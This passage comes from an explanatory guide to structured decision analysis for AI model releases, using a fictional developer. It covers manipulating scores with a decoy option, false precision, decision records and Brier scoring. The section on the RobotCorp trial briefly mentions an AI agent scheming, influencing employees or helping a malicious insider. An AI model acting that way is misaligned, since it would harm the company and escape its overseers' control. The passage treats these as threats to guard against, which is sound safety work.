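At these medians, the money that saves one year of life by controlling toxins would save about 147 years through medicine. The researchers took their figures from published analyses of measures, whether or not anyone adopted them, so the gap doesn't prove that the country was wasting money on this scale. Controlling toxins may also have benefits besides longer lives, and people may reasonably want more protection from dangers that others impose on them. Even so, it is hard to believe that these reasons justify a difference of more than a hundredfold.

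Analyzing one safeguard at a time can't reveal this problem, because each price may look reasonable until someone compares it with the others. Suppose one team at the fictional developer spends $200 million on a safeguard that removes 0.2 percentage points of risk, while another team turns down a $200 million safeguard that would remove 0.5 points. Reversing the two decisions would remove another 0.3 points for the same money. The developer could find such cases by listing the cost per percentage point of risk removed for every safeguard it adopted or rejected in the past year.

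The drug company SmithKline Beecham tried a structured method for choosing research projects in the 1990s. Each research team proposed several versions of its project, including a more expensive and a cheaper one, and the company valued them all the same way. In 1998 Paul Sharpe, who worked there, and the consultant Tom Keelin wrote that the new set of projects was worth 30% more for the same investment. The figure is self-reported and measures the value the company expected from the projects, not what they later earned.

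Few field trials have followed real organisations with and without structured decision methods. Companies make few decisions as large as a model release, and they would rarely let a researcher choose their method at random.

### How a structured analysis can mislead

An analyst who wants a particular answer can get it by adding an option, without changing the existing scores or weights. Suppose someone at the fictional developer wants to release the model immediately and adds option E, release with all safeguards removed. It has an 8% risk, costs nothing and loses no lead. Nobody would choose it, but it stretches the range of risk from 1.2 percentage points to 7.2, so the differences in risk between the other options look small.

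| Option | Total before adding E | Total after adding E |
|---|---|---|
| A. Release now | 50 | 91.7 |
| B. Two months, more safeguards | 69.2 | 83.1 |
| C. Vetted customers only | 80 | 83.5 |
| D. Hold for six months | 50 | 50 |
| E. Release without safeguards | – | 50 |

Option A now wins. The weights are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but they now imply that a percentage point of risk is worth $139 million instead of $833 million. A reader can detect this by dividing each weight by the range of its criterion and asking the executives whether they accept the result. Two other warning signs are an option that nobody would seriously consider and weights that the executives wrote down only after seeing the totals.

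False precision is easier to spot. Two signs are results with more digits than the inputs and single figures where the experts gave ranges. The executives, for example, gave their ratings in multiples of ten. If their rating of 60 for the cost swing could just as well have been 55 or 65, the value of a percentage point lies between $769 million and $909 million. An analyst who reports $833 million as an exact figure, or treats a half-point difference between two totals as meaningful, claims more precision than the ratings support.

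Analysts tend to leave things that are hard to measure out of the table. The fictional table has no column for the small companies that vetting would shut out. If their loss exceeded about $117 million, C would no longer rank above B. The usual sign of this failure is a concern that appears in the text of an analysis but doesn't affect its result. Calculating a break-even value for the missing item is often enough to correct it.

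The choice of method also affects the result, as it did in the comparison of antidepressants by Menzies and colleagues. In the fictional case, the additive and product models both give C, a strict order with risk first gives D, and outranking does not settle the choice. An analysis that uses only one rule without giving a reason for it may hide such differences. Writing down the rule before anyone scores the options, as the CIOMS group recommends for medicines, makes it harder to pick a rule because it gives the desired answer.

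Unaided judgement has most of these problems too. An executive can ignore small companies or prefer an early release without writing anything down. A written analysis at least lets critics redo the calculations, but it can also make a bad decision look better justified than it is.

### A trial with a fictional robotics company

There is much less evidence about AI decisions. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) reports a trial of a method for showing whether decision-makers understand what they are approving. Barrett and colleagues worry that companies increasingly make these decisions in a hurry, and that AI can write a convincing safety document that nobody at the company understands.

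Under the method, specialists first set out the argument that the system is safe, including the evidence that supports it, the simplifications it relies on and where it conflicts with knowledge from other fields. The decision-maker then writes a personal statement covering the safety argument, the system, the decision and the reasons for framing it that way. For each, the decision-maker should be able to explain it in their own words, trace the reasoning, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge the argument and say how to revise it. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it.

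A team of four tried this for 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They played the specialists and the decision-maker at RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software. The company wanted a very low risk of injuries and less than $10 million of damage from faulty code.

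The team started from Google DeepMind's published argument that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming. They found that the argument depended on Google's oversight of the model, which a customer doesn't get. The reviewers had also taken "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit.

The team's decision changed as they worked. They began by asking whether to use the model throughout the company, then narrowed the question to whether to use it for writing product code, and designed new controls. They finally replaced it with a less critical decision, whether to invest in those controls and gather evidence for a possible deployment later. Comparing the case with guidance on human insiders also revealed dangers the team had missed, such as an AI agent influencing employees or helping a malicious employee get into the company's systems.

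Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method drove these changes. That is plausible, but no other team worked on the same problem without the method for comparison. Four capable people with 12 weeks might have noticed anyway that an argument written for Google didn't fit a robotics firm. The method's developer was also an author of the report, and the company was imaginary, so there were no accident data to show whether the new decision was better.

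The team designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but didn't run them. They also never compared the cost of the new controls with the savings from using the agent, so they couldn't tell whether the investment was worthwhile. Perhaps the most useful result for a developer is that writing the personal statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had worked on the safety argument themselves. An executive who sees only a summary would probably have more gaps than they did.

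No one seems to have published a test of this or any similar method inside an AI developer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates what companies write about their procedures. OpenAI scores 75% for stating who makes release decisions and on what basis, and loses marks for being unclear about when it makes them and whether it revisits them. These scores measure how clearly a company writes about its procedures, and a company can follow a clear procedure and still make a bad decision.

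### A record that others can check later

A developer can start collecting its own evidence by recording each decision before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise people will remember their estimates as more accurate than they were. The fictional developer's record might look like this.

| Entry | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Options rejected | A: saves $317 million, including lead, but adds 1.1 points of risk. B: riskier than C and loses more lead. D: costs $683 million more than C for another 0.1 points. |
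| Estimates for A before discussion | 0.5%, 0.8%, 3%, 6% and 10%, with each expert's range and reasons |
| Estimates for A after discussion | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 10% |
| Weights, and whose they were | Risk 0.5, cost 0.3, lead 0.2, from three named executives, with their private ratings attached |
| Break-even values | A is better if the harm is below $29 billion. B is better if the chance that a capable criminal group gets access and tries, despite vetting, is above 23%. |
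| Dissent | The expert who said 10% thinks the panel underestimates stolen accounts. |
| Unresolved | The weights imply that avoiding an incident is worth $83 billion, but the estimate of harm is $50 billion. |
| Review | In six months, or as soon as a test of the vetting is finished |

Later readers can use the estimates from before the discussion to see whether talking moved the group towards the evidence or only towards its most senior member. They can use the break-even values to see which news should have changed the decision. If a test suggests a 36% chance that criminals will get access and try, and the company carries on with C, somebody should have to explain why.

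The dissent needs to be specific enough to check a year later, so a prediction about stolen accounts is more useful than "one expert was more worried." The developer should also record anything the decision-maker didn't understand and whether the choice depended on it, as in the RobotCorp trial.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score. For each forecast, the analyst takes the stated probability *p* and an outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of the squared differences:

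*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower Brier scores are better: a perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, one who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, but 0.30 by saying 100%.

The score is almost useless for judging a forecast of one rare event. If the panel gives option C a 0.9% risk and no incident happens, the panel scores 0.00008, while a forecaster who said there was no risk gets a perfect zero. Even if 0.9% is exactly right, a forecaster who always says zero has a 91% chance of getting the better score over ten such releases, so rewarding forecasters on this basis would teach them to ignore disasters.

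The developer therefore needs forecasts of more common events that bear on the same risk. In the fictional case, the panel might make five forecasts for the first six months.

| Event within six months | Forecast | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired attackers get past the safeguards | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Vetting accepts at least 3 of 20 fake applications from criminals | 20% | Yes | 0.64 |
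| The company bans a customer for attempted misuse | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| A rival releases a model with similar abilities | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Lost sales exceed $250 million | 40% | No | 0.16 |

The errors add up to 1.09, so the Brier score is 1.09 ÷ 5, or about 0.22, which is only slightly better than forecasting 50% every time. The developer should look at the vetting forecast before the average, because that forecast accounts for most of the error and the choice between B and C depends on it.

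Five forecasts are far too few to judge a panel. If the vetting had worked, the score would have been about 0.10, and the same people would have looked much more skilful. The developer should combine the scores from several releases and compare them with a simple baseline, such as forecasts based on how often similar events happened in the past. It should also score each subject separately, because someone who predicts rivals' release dates well may know little about criminals.

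Good scores on these events still leave part of the risk untested. Tests and logs can provide evidence about the first two steps in the expert's chain, but much less about the last, the 20% chance that an attack succeeds on a huge scale. If that figure is actually 60%, option C's risk is 2.7% instead of 0.9%, and the panel could score well for years without anyone noticing the error. Smaller attacks give some evidence about that step, so the panel should also forecast how many of them succeed and how much damage they do.
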